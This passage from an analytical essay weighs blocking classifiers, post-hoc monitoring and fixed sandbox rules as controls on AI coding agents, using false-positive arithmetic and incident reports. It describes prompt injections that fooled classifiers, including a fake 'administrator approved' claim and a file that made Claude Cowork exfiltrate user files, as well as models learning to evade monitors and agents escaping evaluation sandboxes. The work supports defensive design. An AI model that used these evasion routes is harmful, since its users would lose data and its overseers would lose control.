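| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |

The classifier is the same in every row. If a company's agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, nearly all its blocks will be mistakes.

These false blocks add up over a long session. If the classifier checks 500 harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will block two of them on average, and the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. If every block ended the session, only about 13% of such sessions would finish.

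These false blocks are tolerable if the agent can continue after them. According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode typically leads to one retry. Even if only 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous, blocking is worthwhile as long as stopping one dangerous call matters more than avoiding 48 retries, as it easily would if the call would have wiped a production database. If each false block ended a session, stopping that call would mean abandoning up to 48 sessions.

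False blocks are probably not independent. If a company has not told the classifier about one of its servers, every upload to that server may look suspicious, so some sessions will have many false blocks and others none. The share of sessions with at least one false block would then be lower than 87%.

Without a review of the denials, the share of sessions that include one doesn't show that any were correct. Anthropic reports that since mid-May about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, have included a denial, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". By the same arithmetic, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if each session had only 26 harmless calls.

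Ending the run is much less disruptive in an evaluation, because no user is waiting and the developer can run the task again. A developer that loses one harmless run in a thousand wastes about 0.1% of its computing budget.

But the classifier then has to be far more precise on each action. At auto mode's false-positive rate, 99.97% of runs with 2,000 harmless actions would end early. To end only one in a thousand such runs, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm in two million actions. That rate is unrealistic when the classifier has to judge what a user meant. It is more plausible for detecting unexpected internet access, one of the signs that Anthropic's evaluation classifier looks for. Aggressive probing, another of those signs, is harder to distinguish from the hacking that the evaluation asks for.

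### Why repeated misses are not independent

A miss rate for single calls is not enough to predict what happens when an agent keeps trying. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous calls might have a 17% chance of missing each one, or it might always miss the same 17% of dangerous actions and always catch the rest. A test that tries each action once gives the same result in both cases.

Suppose the agent makes three attempts of the same kind, each with a 17% chance of getting through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. This figure comes from Ray's formula for a series of dangerous calls, 1 − (1 − miss rate)^number of calls, which he states requires independence. If the three attempts succeed or fail together, the chance is 17%. If nothing is known about how the misses are related, the chance could be anywhere from 17% to 51%, which is three times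 17%.

Even the 51% figure rests on the assumption that the agent does not learn from a refusal. An agent that knows which rule it broke may next propose a call that the classifier is more likely to miss.

Misses are likely to cluster because the same model reads every call under the same instructions, and a user's remark that it mistakes for consent stays in the conversation. If the classifier allows one forced push because the user said "clean up the PR", it will probably allow the next one too.

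Ray found a similar effect when he added the same short sentence to all 35 injected goals, falsely claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. In eight of 11 models, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, so the same claim worked on many different attacks. One of Google's Gemma models went from missing 23% to missing 80%. Results for the other three models, including two from Anthropic, were inconclusive.

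Clustered misses matter most when someone is searching for them. A test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injections in 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack that he claims works 80% of the time. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the two results are compatible because the test's 72 scenarios did not include this attack. Rehberger's samples were small, so the 80% is only a rough figure for this one attack.

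According to Crosley, every step of the attack was reasonable on its own and the harm came from the combination. A monitor that tracked the earlier steps could block the last one if it detected in time what they added up to, but it would need access to all of them. In the attack on Hugging Face, the steps were spread over the transcripts of about 700 agents.

Adding a second classifier helps only if it fails on different calls. Suppose two classifiers each miss 17% of the calls they should block, and a block from either is enough. They miss 3% if their errors are independent, but still 17% if they miss the same calls. In Ray's tests, models from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with the correct labels. The models may share weaknesses, but they could also agree because the injected goals often gave no clue that they came from an attacker, which would mislead any model in the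 same way. An effective second check would probably have to use different information, such as what a command does when run on an isolated copy of the files.

### Blocking compared with post-hoc monitoring

Post-hoc monitoring uses different information by design, because it can include everything that happened after the call.

| | Blocking classifier | Post-hoc monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the call runs, usually within seconds | Minutes to months later |
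| Context | The session so far, often only part of it | The whole session, its outcome and other sessions |
| Cost | Computation and delay for every checked call | Computation for as many transcripts as the company chooses, plus people's time |
| A false alarm | Costs the agent a retry, or ends the run | Costs a reviewer's time |
| Remedy | The call does not run | Repair, warnings to those affected, and changes to prevent a repeat |
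| Pressure on training | Direct, if a block lowers the model's score | Little, unless the results affect the score |

A check that reads more context usually needs more computation, whether it runs before or after the action. Anthropic measured this with constitutional classifiers, which block harmful answers such as instructions for chemical weapons. A single classifier that read each answer together with the question used 50% more computation than separate classifiers for questions and answers, but it cut successful attacks by more than half, because some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic then reduced the computation by splitting the check into two stages, the first of them lightweight. A blocking classifier has to process the added context on every call it checks, whereas a company can run a computation-heavy post-hoc review on only a sample of its transcripts.

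Post-hoc monitoring is sometimes no more tolerant of false alarms than blocking is. When a coding agent handles a false block by retrying, nobody has to act, but an alert from a post-hoc monitor is useful only if someone investigates it. Review pipelines therefore filter alerts strictly before they reach people, at the risk of discarding a real incident.

Blocking has a more serious disadvantage during training, because penalizing a model for blocked actions can teach it to evade the classifier. A review that only informs people does not reward evasion in this way. But if the company uses the review to decide which examples to keep or which version of the model to release, some of the pressure to evade returns, because versions that the review failed to catch are more likely to be kept.

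The choice between blocking calls and reviewing them later depends mainly on whether the company can undo the harm. Only blocking helps with stolen data. Later review may be enough for a bad habit that a model learns in training, as when Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses both methods against hacking and describes its cyber classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

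### Whether fixed limits should carry the load

Some critics would rely on sandboxes and fixed permissions instead of classifiers, because these controls do not have to estimate whether a call is harmful. When auto mode launched, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

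Even a classifier that always gave the same answer to the same input could be wrong, and nobody could list in advance the inputs it would get wrong. A rule that allows connections only to three addresses has a much more predictable effect. The companies largely accept this argument. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. According to Crosley, Anthropic responded to Rehberger's report by calling auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary was isolation by the operating system and control of outgoing connections.

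Fixed limits have practical drawbacks, however. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. When limits block too much work, people turn them off, as some Codex users did when they switched to Full Access.

A fixed limit also allows any action it permits, regardless of why the agent takes it. InfoQ (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran code in an isolated virtual machine with a list of permitted network addresses. A malicious file caused Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The agent needed Anthropic's address to work, so the address was on the list and the upload went through.

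A classifier that compared the upload with the user's request might have caught this, but Anthropic corrected the flaw with another fixed rule. The original rule failed because it checked the address and not the account. A relay inside the virtual machine now accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so an attacker's credentials no longer work. A more exact rule can therefore prevent some failures that seem to require an understanding of intent, once somebody recognizes which fact the rule should check.

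The rules can contain mistakes, and a network filter will enforce a wrong setting. Before the July break-ins came to light, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense in its evaluations, the configuration of the environment, which mistakenly allowed internet access. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and to have the model under test first try to escape under close supervision.

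Complicated rules are also hard to check. Ray proves that if a rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. A program can always determine this for simpler rules, in which counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit. These simpler rules are enough to enforce spending caps, rate limits and revoked access, but not to decide whether "clean up old branches" includes branches on the server.

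A person or a model also has to translate the user's request into rules. Progent has a model write the list of permitted calls. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, it left much less unneeded access open than auto mode, which is good evidence for narrow permissions. But the model still has to judge intent when it writes or updates the list, and if it misunderstands the request, software will enforce the mistake exactly.

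Ray advises using exact rules wherever a program can check the relevant fact, and a learned classifier only for what is left. This seems right, because the fixed rules then limit the damage when the classifier is wrong. Each control can also stop harm that the other misses. Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack two of its servers. A network filter that permits only those two addresses keeps the agent from reaching a stranger's machine, even if an injected instruction has misled both the agent and the classifier. But the filter would still allow a command that wipes the customer database on one of the two servers, because the address is permitted. Only a check that takes the assignment into account could refuse that command.
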